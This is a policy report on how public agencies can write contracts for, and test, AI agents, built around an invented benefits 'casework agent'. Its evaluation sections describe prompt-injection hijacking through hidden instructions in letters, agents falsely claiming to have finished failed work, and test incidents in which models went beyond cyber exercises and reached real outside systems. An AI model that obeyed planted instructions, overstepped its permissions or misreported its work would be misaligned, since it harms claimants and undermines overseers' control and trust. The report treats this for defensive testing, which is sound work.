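Human oversight is the vaguest duty in most of these texts. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make it concrete. A buyer would state which decisions need a person's confirmation, who may suspend the system, and where unusual cases go. The buyer would then make each point a mandatory requirement, a scored criterion or a condition of acceptance. The example clause lets an official override any AI recommendation and requires the system to log both the recommendation and the final decision. Like the Australian override, it would not cover a letter that the agent sends without making a recommendation. The proposal is conceptual,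 and the researchers leave testing it for later work.

### What signed contracts contain

Model clauses help only if signed contracts include them. Kim and Kesari, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, sorted the 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah by subject. They classed 77% as boilerplate, such as terms on indemnities or on disasters that prevent performance. Transparency provisions, which include audit rights and reporting duties, made up 5.3%, cybersecurity provisions 3.0%, and fairness and accountability provisions 2.4%.

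That comes to about 200 provisions on transparency, slightly fewer than one per contract, and about 90 on fairness, fewer than one for every two contracts. Some contracts may have several, so many others probably have none.

The figures need care because Kim and Kesari call the work ongoing research and give little detail on how they chose the contracts or classified the provisions. Their four categories do not account for about 12% of the provisions. Shares of provisions are also a poor measure of protection, since long government contracts are mostly boilerplate and one well-written audit right can protect the government more than five weak ones. The number of the 215 contracts that let the government test the system would be more useful. Still, an average of less than one provision per contract on audits or reporting is low.

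Kim and Kesari's main case resembles the casework agent. In 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency hired Fast Enterprises to build MiDAS, a system that used algorithms to detect fraud. Over the next two years it wrongly accused more than 34,000 people. Kim and Kesari report a false-positive rate of 93% and a $20 million settlement. They found no meaningful provisions on algorithmic transparency, bias testing or independent performance audits in either the Fast Enterprises contract or the $78 million Deloitte contract for MiDAS's replacement.

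They argue that such clauses could have exposed the problem early. That is plausible, because checking even 50 accusations would almost certainly have revealed an error rate that high. But someone at the agency would still have had to order the check and act on the results.

### Why one state's wording spreads

American states often share contracts to avoid the work of a full purchase. A lead state runs the competition and negotiates the terms, and other states and cities then buy under the same contract. The main channel is ValuePoint, a programme of the National Association of State Procurement Officials. Kim and Kesari analysed EPIC's 2023 collection of 621 state AI contracts and found that ValuePoint had handled more than four in five.

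The lead state's lawyers therefore draft terms for dozens of governments that took no part in the drafting. If they leave out a right to the agent's logs, every government that joins the contract lacks that right unless it negotiates an addition. The average contract in EPIC's collection lasted seven years, so an omission from a 2023 contract could last until 2030, far longer than any current model is likely to remain in use.

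The same mechanism could spread a good clause just as fast. Kim and Kesari want the association to bring states together to write model AI clauses, which they think could take 12 months. They also want shorter contracts, with renewal dependent on tests. Someone who wants safer agents in state government would probably achieve more by persuading one lead state, such as Utah, than by persuading ten cities.

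### How cities buy AI

Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024 and found that much of the cities' AI never went through a formal competition or contract negotiation. Employees bought cheap tools with a government purchasing card, used free ones, accepted donations, or joined another government's contract. In the first three cases, the city usually accepted the vendor's terms unchanged, which leaves little room for model clauses.

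Cities set spending thresholds because they treat price as a rough measure of risk. This works for furniture but not for an agent that costs $30 a month and can read and send an official's email.

Even in formal purchases, cities struggled to get information from vendors. Vendors cited intellectual property when they declined to complete FactSheets or to break down accuracy by demographic group. Cities that received figures often could not interpret them. One privacy specialist described asking vendors for a standard statistic and having no idea whether the answer was good. Cities also had to sign a contract before they could use a system behind a vendor's paywall. Several employees regretted terms they had negotiated before harms appeared.

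Some vendors added AI to products that a city already had under contract and refused to let the city opt out. A supplier of case-management software could introduce an agent in the same way, without a new purchase that would trigger a review. One city stopped paying for Zoom over an unwanted AI notetaker, but few cities could as easily drop the software that runs their benefits office.

The reviewers' authority made a large difference. In one city that required an AI review before any purchase, an IT director turned down a vendor that called basic performance data "proprietary". In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and purchases went ahead even though vendors had failed to meet the city's standards. Three of the seven cities had set up AI reviews outside the formal purchasing process, so they could also examine free and cheap tools.

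San José sorts requests by risk, according to Kim and Kesari. The city's Digital Privacy Office approves low-risk systems without delay. High-risk systems need an impact assessment and a completed FactSheet, and then go through security and privacy reviews, testing and monitoring. The casework agent would belong in the high-risk group.

The researchers found their interviewees through personal contacts, and the sample leans towards large cities and includes no vendors. They finished the interviews before agents were common in government. Smaller cities have fewer specialists and are probably in a worse position than large ones.

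### California's order and other state rules

California is trying to set conditions for AI vendors as well as their products. On 30 March 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-5-26, which gave two state departments 120 days, until 28 July, to recommend new vendor certifications. Companies would have to attest to and explain their safeguards against risks such as bias, civil rights violations and illegal content (StateScoop, 2026).

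Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) called the order legally modest. Akin's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) says it does not have the force of law or reopen existing contracts, and Cleary Gottlieb's *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement* (2026) says only that the certifications "may be incorporated" into state contracting. The certifications would also rely on self-attestation, which worked badly for the Pentagon. The three named risks mostly concern what a model produces or whom it treats unfairly, so a vendor could truthfully certify all three and still sell an agent that deletes records without asking.

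The order also responds to federal supply-chain risk designations. It directs the state's chief information security officer to review them and issue guidance for state buyers, as Wiley's *California's AI Executive Order Establishes New Trust and Safety Procurement Standards* (2026) explains. Newsom signed the order less than four weeks after Anthropic received formal notice of its designation, so the guidance could let California keep buying from a company the Pentagon has excluded.

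Other states mostly place duties on their own agencies. WashU Law's *Government Use of AI* reports that Connecticut bars agencies from using AI that discriminates unlawfully and requires data-privacy terms in state contracts. California already makes agencies assess risks before deployment and submit generative AI contracts for review. That review would let a state official ask what an agent is allowed to do before the state signs the contract.

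## Defining the agent and the changes that must be reported

Clauses on testing, reporting and approval all refer to "the agent", so an agency has to decide what that term means before drafting them. The contract needs a general definition, which determines what kinds of product the agent clauses cover, and a detailed description of the product the agency is buying. It also needs a rule for changes, because most agents depend on a hosted model (one that runs on the servers of its developer or a cloud company), and the host will probably replace that model before the contract ends.

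### Which products count as agents

Buyers who worry about missing something tend to define AI too broadly. The Coalition for Government Procurement's *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* cites a California privacy rule that critics said would cover spreadsheets and calculators. California narrowed the rule to technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. In an agent contract, that wording could exclude the casework agent, as the federal definition of high-impact AI might.

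A better definition describes how the software works. It covers software in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of steps with tools. The casework agent meets this definition no matter who makes the final decision. A spell-checker does not, even if it contains a language model, because it only suggests corrections to text somebody is typing.

Product names make a definition too narrow. A clause on "agents built on GPT-5" would soon cover nothing, since OpenAI plans to shut that model down on 11 December 2026, 16 months after the date in its version name. OpenAI also plans to close Agent Builder, its tool for building agents, on 30 November, after about six months' notice. The clause should therefore contain the general definition, and names and version numbers should go in a system description that the parties can update.

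### The system description

The description of the agent can be a table in the schedule of supplies, which ranks above the vendor's licence in GSA's order of precedence. It has to cover much more than the model. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), a review of 24 sources on evaluating and governing agents, places control of a running agent in the software layer that coordinates its identities, memory, tool permissions, approvals and logs.

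The entries below are for the invented casework agent. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the scaffold gives the model before each case.

| Field | Entry for the casework agent | Risk if the field is blank |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Exact version, name of the host, automatic upgrades off | The integrator can swap the model without breaking the contract |
| Scaffold | Release 3.2, with a dated copy of the system prompt | The agency tests one release and runs another |
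| Tools | Search case files, edit contact details, send replies, propose stopping a payment | New powers arrive as ordinary updates |
| Credentials | Its own account, without permission to stop payments | The agent uses a caseworker's login, and the logs cannot tell them apart |
| Data reached | Incoming letters and open cases | The agent can open staff files or closed cases |
| Memory | Notes on each case for two years, with nothing shared between claimants | A fact about one claimant turns up in another's letter |
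| Starting other agents | None | Extra agents work with the same credentials and no description |
| Subcontractors | The model's developer, the cloud host, a firm that scans letters | Nobody knows who must pass on news of a fault |
| Unattended running | At most four hours or 3,000 actions before a person checks a sample | An error can repeat all night |

The agent's description should name the host because the host can determine when a model is retired. The retirement dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* apply to platforms Anthropic operates, while Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service set different dates. Two agencies using the same Claude model can therefore have different deadlines for replacing it.

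Tools and credentials need separate entries because the agency's database may still accept a credential for an action after the scaffold stops offering the model the tool for it. If the integrator removed the tool for stopping payments but left the permission on the account, an agent that could run code might still be able to stop a payment.

The limit on unattended running applies to actions as well as hours because models get faster. On 8 October OpenAI added an "Ultrafast" mode to one of its models, and an agent using such a mode might do far more in the same four hours.

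The description should also state who controls each setting. If agency staff can lengthen the runs or add a tool, they need to tell the integrator when they do so.

### Tiers based on harm

A tier is a group of agents that need about the same amount of testing and reporting. The agency can assign an agent to a tier based on how much harm its worst permitted action could do and how easily someone could undo that action. Bristows counts actions that trigger other processes as riskier. Editing an address is an example, because the payment system will use whatever address the agent entered.

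Three tiers are probably enough. Low-tier agents read, sort or draft, and an employee can correct their mistakes in minutes. Middle-tier agents edit records or send messages, but the agency can normally correct an error before it harms anyone. An agent belongs in the high tier if it could harm someone's finances, rights or safety before anyone notices, or could do something irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

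The casework agent belongs in the high tier because its letters state appeal deadlines. Suppose the law allows 30 days and a letter says 60. The agency can correct this with a second letter during the first 30 days, but perhaps not afterwards, and with 20,000 cases a month it will not notice most wrong letters in time. Without the letters, the agent would seem to belong in the middle tier, since it can only propose stopping a payment.

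Bidders can lower the tier by removing a permission. For example, the casework agent might move down to the middle tier if ordinary software calculated each deadline and inserted it in a fixed paragraph that the agent could not edit. The method's weakness is that it assesses each action separately. Reading a medical letter and sending a routine email each do little harm, but an agent that can do both can send the letter to a stranger.

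### Published scales of autonomy

Researchers have published several scales of autonomy, and a buyer may want to use one in a contract, for example by specifying "no higher than level 3". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The scale is easy to follow, and it treats autonomy as the designer's choice, so even a very capable model can be given little autonomy.

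The casework agent would sit at two levels of this scale, because caseworkers approve its proposals to stop payments but only observe its letters. The scale does not measure harm. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs unsupervised in the background but has only a calculator, which makes it highly autonomous and nearly harmless. They also count other AI agents as possible users, so a supplier could make another agent the "approver". A contract that borrows the scale should apply it to each class of action and require a named person as the user.

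*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) adapts its autonomy scale from the one used for self-driving cars, with levels running from a system that can do a single automated task to one that does every task without oversight. Counting tasks works badly in an office, where an agent that only issues payments may be more dangerous than one that sorts, labels and summarises files. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) uses levels to argue that people give up more control as autonomy rises. That argument is a good reason to be wary of the top level, but a benefits agency mostly has to classify agents below it.

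Most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and tests. These benchmarks measure what an agent can do, but a contract has to specify what the agent is allowed to do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) assigns an agent separate levels for capability and permission, and the capability level informs the permission level without determining it. This separation is useful when the model changes, because a more capable model does not automatically get wider permissions.

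*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) comes closest to tiers based on harm, scoring an agent's code for impact and human oversight. But the integrator would have to show the agency its scaffold code, and the code may not reveal which permissions an administrator has given the agent's account.

### Industry's three tiers

The Coalition for Government Procurement proposed its tiers for a different purpose, to decide which contracts GSA's AI clause should cover. Incidental use means AI inside ordinary commercial tools. Supporting use means custom workflows that help with the work but do not drive the deliverables. Core use means AI that directly produces contract outputs or makes decisions. The Coalition wanted the clause to cover only core use.

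This would spare suppliers a lot of paperwork about their own drafting aids, which GSA's final clause also leaves out. It works badly for agents because AI can be unimportant to a contract and still do harm. If a vendor added an agent to its case-management software, the agent might count as incidental even if it deleted files. The integrator could call the casework agent "supporting" because caseworkers decide on payments.

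The boundaries are also hard to draw. GSA's June draft exempted language models that were "incidental to the primary purpose" of the purchase. In August the same association, under the name Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, objected that "incidental" had no objective test. It also objected that an exemption for models "embedded in" a common commercial product might not cover an identical product that called a model on someone else's server. Both objections are fair, but the association's own proposal equally lacks an objective test.

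### How a model changes without anyone asking

Developers offer aliases, names that point to whichever version is current. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company changed the model behind its "chat-latest" alias on 7 October and again on 24 November 2026. An agency that tested an agent that used this alias every quarter could miss a version. OpenAI recommends other models for products in regular use, but a plain licence would not stop an integrator from choosing the alias.

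Cloud companies may also upgrade a model themselves. Varshney (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, explained that by default a model upgrades automatically when a newer version becomes the default or the old one retires. On Azure Government, Microsoft's cloud for American public bodies, customers can choose to upgrade at either of those points or opt out, and they get at least two weeks' notice of a new default version. If an integrator never checks this setting, the benefits agency could get a new model that neither of them chose.

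### The cost of each way to handle change

Fixing the version gives the agency the most stability, because its test results still apply to the model it uses. But the agency forgoes improvements, and no version lasts indefinitely. The version of Claude Sonnet 4 dated 14 May 2025 stopped working on Anthropic's platforms 13 months later. Microsoft's standard model lifecycle is 18 months. A three-year contract will therefore probably outlast two models. On Azure Government, an agent whose owner has opted out of upgrades stops working when its model retires. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity that keeps a retired model running, but an agency would have to budget for it.

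Advance notice is easy for the integrator to give if the developer already provides it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models and three for specialised variants, though previews may get only two weeks. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for public models. On 23 November it gave exactly 60 days' notice that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5, so users have to test a replacement over Christmas. Zava recommends asking for the developer's notice together with the integrator's proposed migration dates, which would show how much of the notice period the integrator has used.

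GSA's June draft would have required 30 days' notice before material changes such as a switch of provider, according to Parker Poe (2026). Waiting 30 days to install an urgent security fix would be dangerous, so the contract should let the integrator install it at once and report it the same day.

Notifying the agency after a change is easiest for the supplier, and GSA's final clause uses this arrangement for changes that make a model worse. Until it is notified, the agency is exposed to any errors the change causes, which is acceptable for small repairs but not for a new model.

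Retesting gives the agency evidence about the changed agent, but it can be expensive. If a caseworker needs ten minutes to mark each result on a secret set of 500 old letters, a retest takes about 83 hours and costs $5,000 at $60 an hour. A $3 million contract can afford two retests a year. But if the integrator edits the system prompt every week and each edit triggers a retest, the cost rises to $260,000 a year, nearly 9% of the contract's value.

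Even then, a retest of this size can catch a serious decline but not a modest one. The 500 letters produce about 3,000 actions and, at the usual rate, three errors. If a new model doubled the rate, the agency would expect six errors, which could easily occur by chance at the old rate.

The agency should also keep its letters and marking method somewhere it controls. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation service to close on 30 November, and a customer that relied on it had to move its tests elsewhere.

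### Which changes to the casework agent are material

The contract could treat a change as material if it replaces the model version, adds a tool, credential or type of data, weakens a check on the agent, or lets the agent run unattended for longer. Any other change would be material only if it altered the agent's results on the 500 letters by more than an agreed amount.

A new model version is always material under this definition, even if the developer calls it minor. The integrator gives notice, the agency retests the agent on the 500 letters, and the old version stays in use until the agency accepts the new one. The integrator should switch well before the developer retires the old version, so the agency can go back to it if claimants complain. Bidders can include two of these retests a year in their price.

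Suppose the integrator offers a tool that lets the agent stop payments itself. The 500 letters would reveal almost nothing about this change, because the model reads and writes as well as before. A rule that required notice only when an agent moved to a higher tier would also miss it, since the casework agent is already in the top tier. The new tool should require a signed contract amendment and its own tests, and the agency should be free to refuse it.

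Edits to the system prompt are harder to classify. Correcting a phone number is trivial, but an instruction to close any case after 14 days without a reply could make people lose their benefits. The integrator should not be the only judge of whether an edit is trivial. It can send every edit to the agency, which runs the 500 letters automatically and has a caseworker look only at results that differ. Some results will differ even if the edit has no effect, because an agent may treat the same letter differently on different days. If two runs of the unchanged agent disagree on five letters, a threshold of 15 letters leaves room for that variation.

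Each new version must be compared with the last version the agency fully tested. Otherwise the integrator could make ten edits that each changed ten results, and none would count as material.

Letting an agent run longer without a check is a material change, even if its software stays the same. If an agent handles 900 cases in an eight-hour day and is checked every four hours, a misread date format could affect up to 450 cases between checks. If the agency let it run unchecked for 16 hours, the same mistake could affect up to 1,800 cases. Testing letters one at a time would not reveal this risk, so the agency would first need to run the agent on invented cases for the full 16 hours.

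## Writing the evaluation requirement

An evaluation clause sets out which tests an agent must pass, who runs them and what counts as a pass. Bidders may instead offer the model's benchmark scores, which have risen quickly. Koch and Wellbrock cite Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work at a computer's command line, on which success rates rose from 20% in 2025 to 77.3% in 2026. These scores measure ability, but a benefits agency also needs to know whether its agent keeps to its permissions and admits its mistakes.

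### What a benchmark score leaves out

Developers usually run a benchmark with its own tools and tasks. The casework agent uses the integrator's tools, and each case involves about six actions it could get wrong. If it got each action right 99% of the time, which would be an excellent score on most benchmarks, about 6% of its cases, or nearly 1,200 a month, would still contain an error.

The score may also be misleading. Koch and Wellbrock cite research showing that small choices in the design of an agent benchmark can distort measured performance by up to 100% in relative terms, so a reported success rate of 60% might really be 30%.

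Safety results from a chat window are an even poorer guide. The same review reports that a model's refusals in text do not reliably carry over to its use of tools. A model that declines to tell a stranger about a claimant's illness might still attach her medical letter to an email. In one agent safety benchmark with 2,000 test cases, none of the 16 agents tested scored above 60%. Newer agents may do better, but even a good result would be based on different tools and permissions from those of the casework agent.

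### Six things to test

The table shows a possible test for the casework agent. The pass marks are invented, like the rest of the example, but the arithmetic behind them applies to any agent with similar numbers.

| Subject | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 3,000 old letters for which the agency knows the right outcome | At most 26 cases with an error, and none with a wrong appeal deadline |
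| Permissions | 300 letters that tempt the agent to exceed its powers | No attempt to exceed them, even one that the system blocks |
| Hidden instructions | 40 attacks planted in letters, with 25 attempts each | No attack that discloses data or changes a record |
| Stopping | 300 stop orders at random moments | All work ends within ten seconds, with a list of unfinished steps |
| Honest reporting | 300 cases in which a tool fails without warning | No claim that the agent finished work it did not finish |
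| Repeatability | 500 letters, ten runs each | The right outcome in all ten runs for at least 460 letters |

To judge task success, the marker should check the case file after the agent has finished, because the agent's closing message may describe a change that was never made to the file. The old letters should include awkward ones, such as a letter from a claimant's neighbour or two letters that contradict each other.

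The permissions test counts attempts as well as successes. If the agent tries to stop a payment and the database blocks the attempt, nobody is harmed. But the attempt shows that only the database keeps the agent from stopping payments, and a later change to the account could remove that protection.

In agent hijacking, an attacker hides a command in something the agent will read, such as a line of tiny print at the foot of a letter telling it to send the claimant's full history to another address. The model receives the agency's instructions and the letter's text together, and it may follow the attacker's command. The pass mark depends on what the attack achieves, because an agent that follows the command but has no means of sending the file is safer than one that usually resists but can send anything to anyone.

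Some products would struggle even with the stopping test, which sounds like the easiest. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used agents and found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four others ran autonomously with no documented way to stop them. On some business platforms, the customer's only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. If the benefits agency had to shut down all its agents to halt one, its staff might hesitate for too long.

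To test whether the agent reports its work honestly, the agency has to cause failures deliberately. It could make the record system reject every tenth edit, then compare the agent's account of its work with a log that separate software keeps. An agent that writes "address updated" after a rejected edit fails the test, even if it handled the letter perfectly. The same test should check whether the agent tells claimants that a person has reviewed their case when nobody has.

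Repeatability matters because two different problems can produce the same average. Suppose an agent gets 98% of 5,000 runs right. It might fail on the same ten of the 500 letters every time, in which case the agency can find out what those letters have in common and send similar ones to a caseworker. Or it might fail on every letter about once in 50 runs, in which case the agency cannot predict which claimants will be affected. The agency can tell these cases apart only by running the same letters repeatedly.

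### How many runs are enough

Passing every test case is only limited evidence that an agent is reliable. If the agent's true failure rate is *p* and the agency runs *n* independent cases, the chance that all of them succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. An agent with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect result, so statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

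The next table applies this to an agent that handles 20,000 cases a month. Marking costs $10 a letter, the same as in a retest.

| Clean runs | Failure rate the result still allows | Bad cases a month | Cost of marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 200 | $3,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 120 | $5,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 | $30,000 |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 1 | $600,000 |

An agent can pass 300 tests without a failure and still give 200 claimants a month the wrong deadline. After 3,000 clean runs, which would cost 1% of the value of a $3 million contract, there could still be 20 wrong deadlines a month. To rule out more than one, the agency would have to check as many runs as the agent handles cases in three months. If 20 wrong deadlines a month are too many, the agency would do better to have ordinary software calculate the deadline than to pay for more testing.

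A test with one failure still gives a usable bound, but a looser one of about 4.7/*n*, so one wrong deadline in 3,000 cases would put the bound at about 32 a month. A good agent can also fail through bad luck. An agent that gets the deadline wrong in only one case in 5,000, or four times a month, has about a 45% chance of at least one wrong deadline in 3,000 cases. Bidders will charge for that risk unless the clause allows a second attempt with new letters.

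For ordinary errors, a limit of zero would be unreasonable. The casework agent makes about 120 errors a month, or 0.6% of its cases, so a test of 3,000 cases should produce about 18. With a limit of 18, an agent that performed exactly as expected would fail nearly half the time. With a limit of 26, it would pass about 97% of the time, while an agent with twice the error rate would pass about 5% of the time.

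The formula assumes independent runs, and suppliers can break that assumption without meaning to deceive. Running the agent ten times on each of 300 letters produces 3,000 runs but covers only 300 letters. The repeated runs show how consistent the agent is but reveal little about how it handles other letters. The agent's memory can also carry information from one run to the next, so the tester should clear it between cases.

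Rare kinds of letter need their own sample. If 1% of letters arrive in a foreign language, a random sample of 300 will contain about three of them. Even if the agent handles all three correctly, that result would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 63% on such letters. The agency should add a few hundred of them to the sample and report the result separately, since the people who write them may have the most trouble correcting a mistake.

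The clause must also require the supplier to report every run. An agent with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of passing 300 cases without a failure. If the supplier runs the whole test ten times and reports only the best result, the chance of showing no failures rises to about 40%. An engineer who fixes a small fault and restarts the test each time may honestly believe that only the last run counts. But if the engineer uses the same letters each time, the agent may end up fitted to them.

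### Why live use can be worse than the test

The upper bound applies only to cases like the ones in the test. A change in benefits law, a redesigned form or a postal strike would bring in kinds of letters that the sample did not contain. The agent may also behave differently after four hours of continuous work than it does when it handles a single letter starting with an empty memory.

Attackers make the difference larger because they choose their cases. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June, published hijacking tests on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent had an ordinary task to do in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated offices, banks and other settings, and met a malicious instruction along the way. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers then wrote new attacks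 for that model, and the strongest of those succeeded 81% of the time.

The institute also repeated the same attacks. On one set of malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. The casework test therefore gives each attack 25 attempts. Even if a hostile letter worked only 1% of the time, an attacker could send 100 of them at little cost and have a 63% chance of at least one success.

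Newer models have long since replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so these percentages do not describe current agents. The difference between 11% and 81% still shows that the choice of attacks can greatly change the result. An agency that bought a standard list of attacks would have measured the agent's resistance only to attacks that were already known. Resistance also varies by model. In September 2025, CAISI reported that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents using the leading American models it tested.

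### What vendors report when they test themselves

The supplier should test the agent before delivery because it knows the product best and can test it most cheaply. It is less clear how much the buyer can learn from the supplier's account of the results.

The most direct evidence comes from *Disclosure or Marketing?*, which examined 39 FactSheets that vendors had given the GovAI Coalition by October 2025 and included interviews with 19 people from vendors and public agencies. Two reviewers with expertise in AI evaluation scored each form with a published rubric. Although the form asks for performance results, vendors gave none in 21 of the 39. Eighteen of those 21 forms named or described a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number.

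Vendors that did give numbers often left out the information needed to interpret them. One reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". At that rate the casework agent would mishandle 2,000 cases a month, but without a description of the test nobody can tell whether the figure would apply to casework. Another vendor, asked about performance, reported how much time its product saved on writing reports. None of the vendors had used a public dataset.

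The interviews help explain this. The coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable registry, and several vendors saw them as a way to attract customers but also wrote with competitors and lawyers in mind. A vendor might answer more fully in private, and one city's privacy specialist described getting a franker answer from a vendor that "felt safe in the relationship". The sample shows that vendors can easily answer an open question about performance without disclosing how well their systems perform. It is small and covers many kinds of AI, so it cannot show how agent vendors in particular behave.

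A contract could require the supplier to state the exact version it tested, the number of cases and where they came from, the number of failures of each kind, and how many times it ran the test. A statement such as "Release 3.2 made 12 errors in 3,000 letters from last year's archive on the first test run" is useful to a caseworker with no training in statistics.

Public information about the agents themselves is no better. Staufer and colleagues looked for safety documents on 30 general-purpose agents available at the end of 2025. They found no published internal safety test results for 25 of them and no public information about third-party testing for 23. Only four had a system card (a developer's report on its testing) for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Nine reported capability benchmarks, so developers were more willing to publish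 capability results than safety results.

The index had the largest gaps for business platforms, which an integrator might well use for casework. Two-thirds of their safety entries were blank, compared with 44% for chat products. HubSpot's Breeze Agents, for example, had undergone penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system, but the company gave no methods or results.

The index covers only what developers published or told the researchers, so a blank entry does not prove that nobody ran a test. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, and only four gave substantive comments. Unlike a researcher, a government buyer can require bidders to disclose unpublished test results.

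### What government testers can offer

CAISI, part of the standards body NIST, is the main American source of help with evaluation. On 18 March 2026 it signed an agreement with GSA to support testing on the USAi platform. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) lists guidelines for assessments before deployment and tools agencies can use to measure performance afterwards. GSA added that CAISI would help it choose and interpret benchmarks and carry out hands-on tests in real federal workflows. The two also planned checklists for other agencies.

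This division of labour is sensible because CAISI knows how to design an attack or estimate an error rate, and the agencies know what a correct decision looks like. But the agreement only offers methods and tools. It does not commit CAISI to test the agent that a particular benefits agency wants to buy, and even with a checklist, someone still has to mark 3,000 letters.

CAISI also evaluates individual models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, in April 2026, according to NIST. A benefits agency could use a CAISI report to rule out a model that is easy to hijack, much as it would reuse a cloud provider's security file, but it would still have to test the integrator's scaffold. NIST has also organised a consortium with six task groups on measuring and evaluating AI.

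Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does similar work on the most capable models and publishes Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations. Japan, Canada, Singapore and South Korea also have institutes. These bodies mostly examine models that millions of people use, and they would be overwhelmed if every public buyer sent them an agent to evaluate. They could help most by maintaining a secret, regularly updated collection of hijacking attacks, because many agencies face the same attacks and few employ anyone who can write new ones.

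Testing of the casework agent could be split three ways. The integrator tests it before delivery and hands over the complete results. The agency tests it on its own secret letters, since its caseworkers can mark the results. An independent assessor tests it against hidden instructions, which take skill and ingenuity to devise. The agency should choose the assessor and pay it directly, even if it recovers the cost through the contract price, so that the assessor's next job does not depend on pleasing the integrator.

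The agency can keep the cost down by testing in stages. Before the award, it might give each of three bidders' agents 300 letters, which would cost $9,000 to mark and expose the worst agents. At acceptance, it would test only the winner's agent on the full set. After that, it would repeat a smaller test every quarter and after any material change.

### A test environment that cannot do harm

A casework agent tested in an isolated system needs the same model version, scaffold, system prompt and permissions as the live agent. Removing the email tool for safety would mean testing a different agent, so the tester should connect the tool to a dummy mail server that accepts every message and delivers none.

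Even specialists can fail to isolate a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which AISI asked the company's Claude Mythos 5 model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did for such tests. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default.

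In four other cases, the evaluators did not know that the models had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude models were told in an evaluation partner's tests that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts in which models had internet access, and a fourth incident was found among them in August. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

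The model's task in all these tests was to attack computers, with the usual cyber safeguards switched off, so nine in 43 doesn't estimate how often an office agent would misbehave. The practical lessons still apply. Somebody other than the agent's supplier should try to reach the internet from the test system before the agent starts. The clause should also specify who must watch the network traffic and who pays if a test letter reaches a real claimant.

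### Who sees the results

The agency needs the raw logs and every failed case, because a summary can hide a mistake in the analysis. In May 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic (METR, 2026). Anthropic had surveyed its staff about whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model could automate research, and its summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, partly because of its own tests of the model, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the report's evidence. A buyer that has only the supplier's evidence cannot check the supplier's conclusions in this way.

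METR's October review is a better example of what a public version can leave out. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August claim that there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

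The reviewers had read the internal report, which included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. Those examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A government buyer with only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much. The review was also fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked from the report alone. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the text. Readers know that it did neither, and that the reviewers did not change their conclusions, only because the reviewers disclosed the terms.

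Wider access for evaluators did not solve the problem. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data on how far AI was speeding up its own research, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning behind that judgement.

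In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra works at METR, so this is partly a standard for her own employer. Her best argument is that outsiders who see only a verdict cannot tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, so companies could hire the friendly one.

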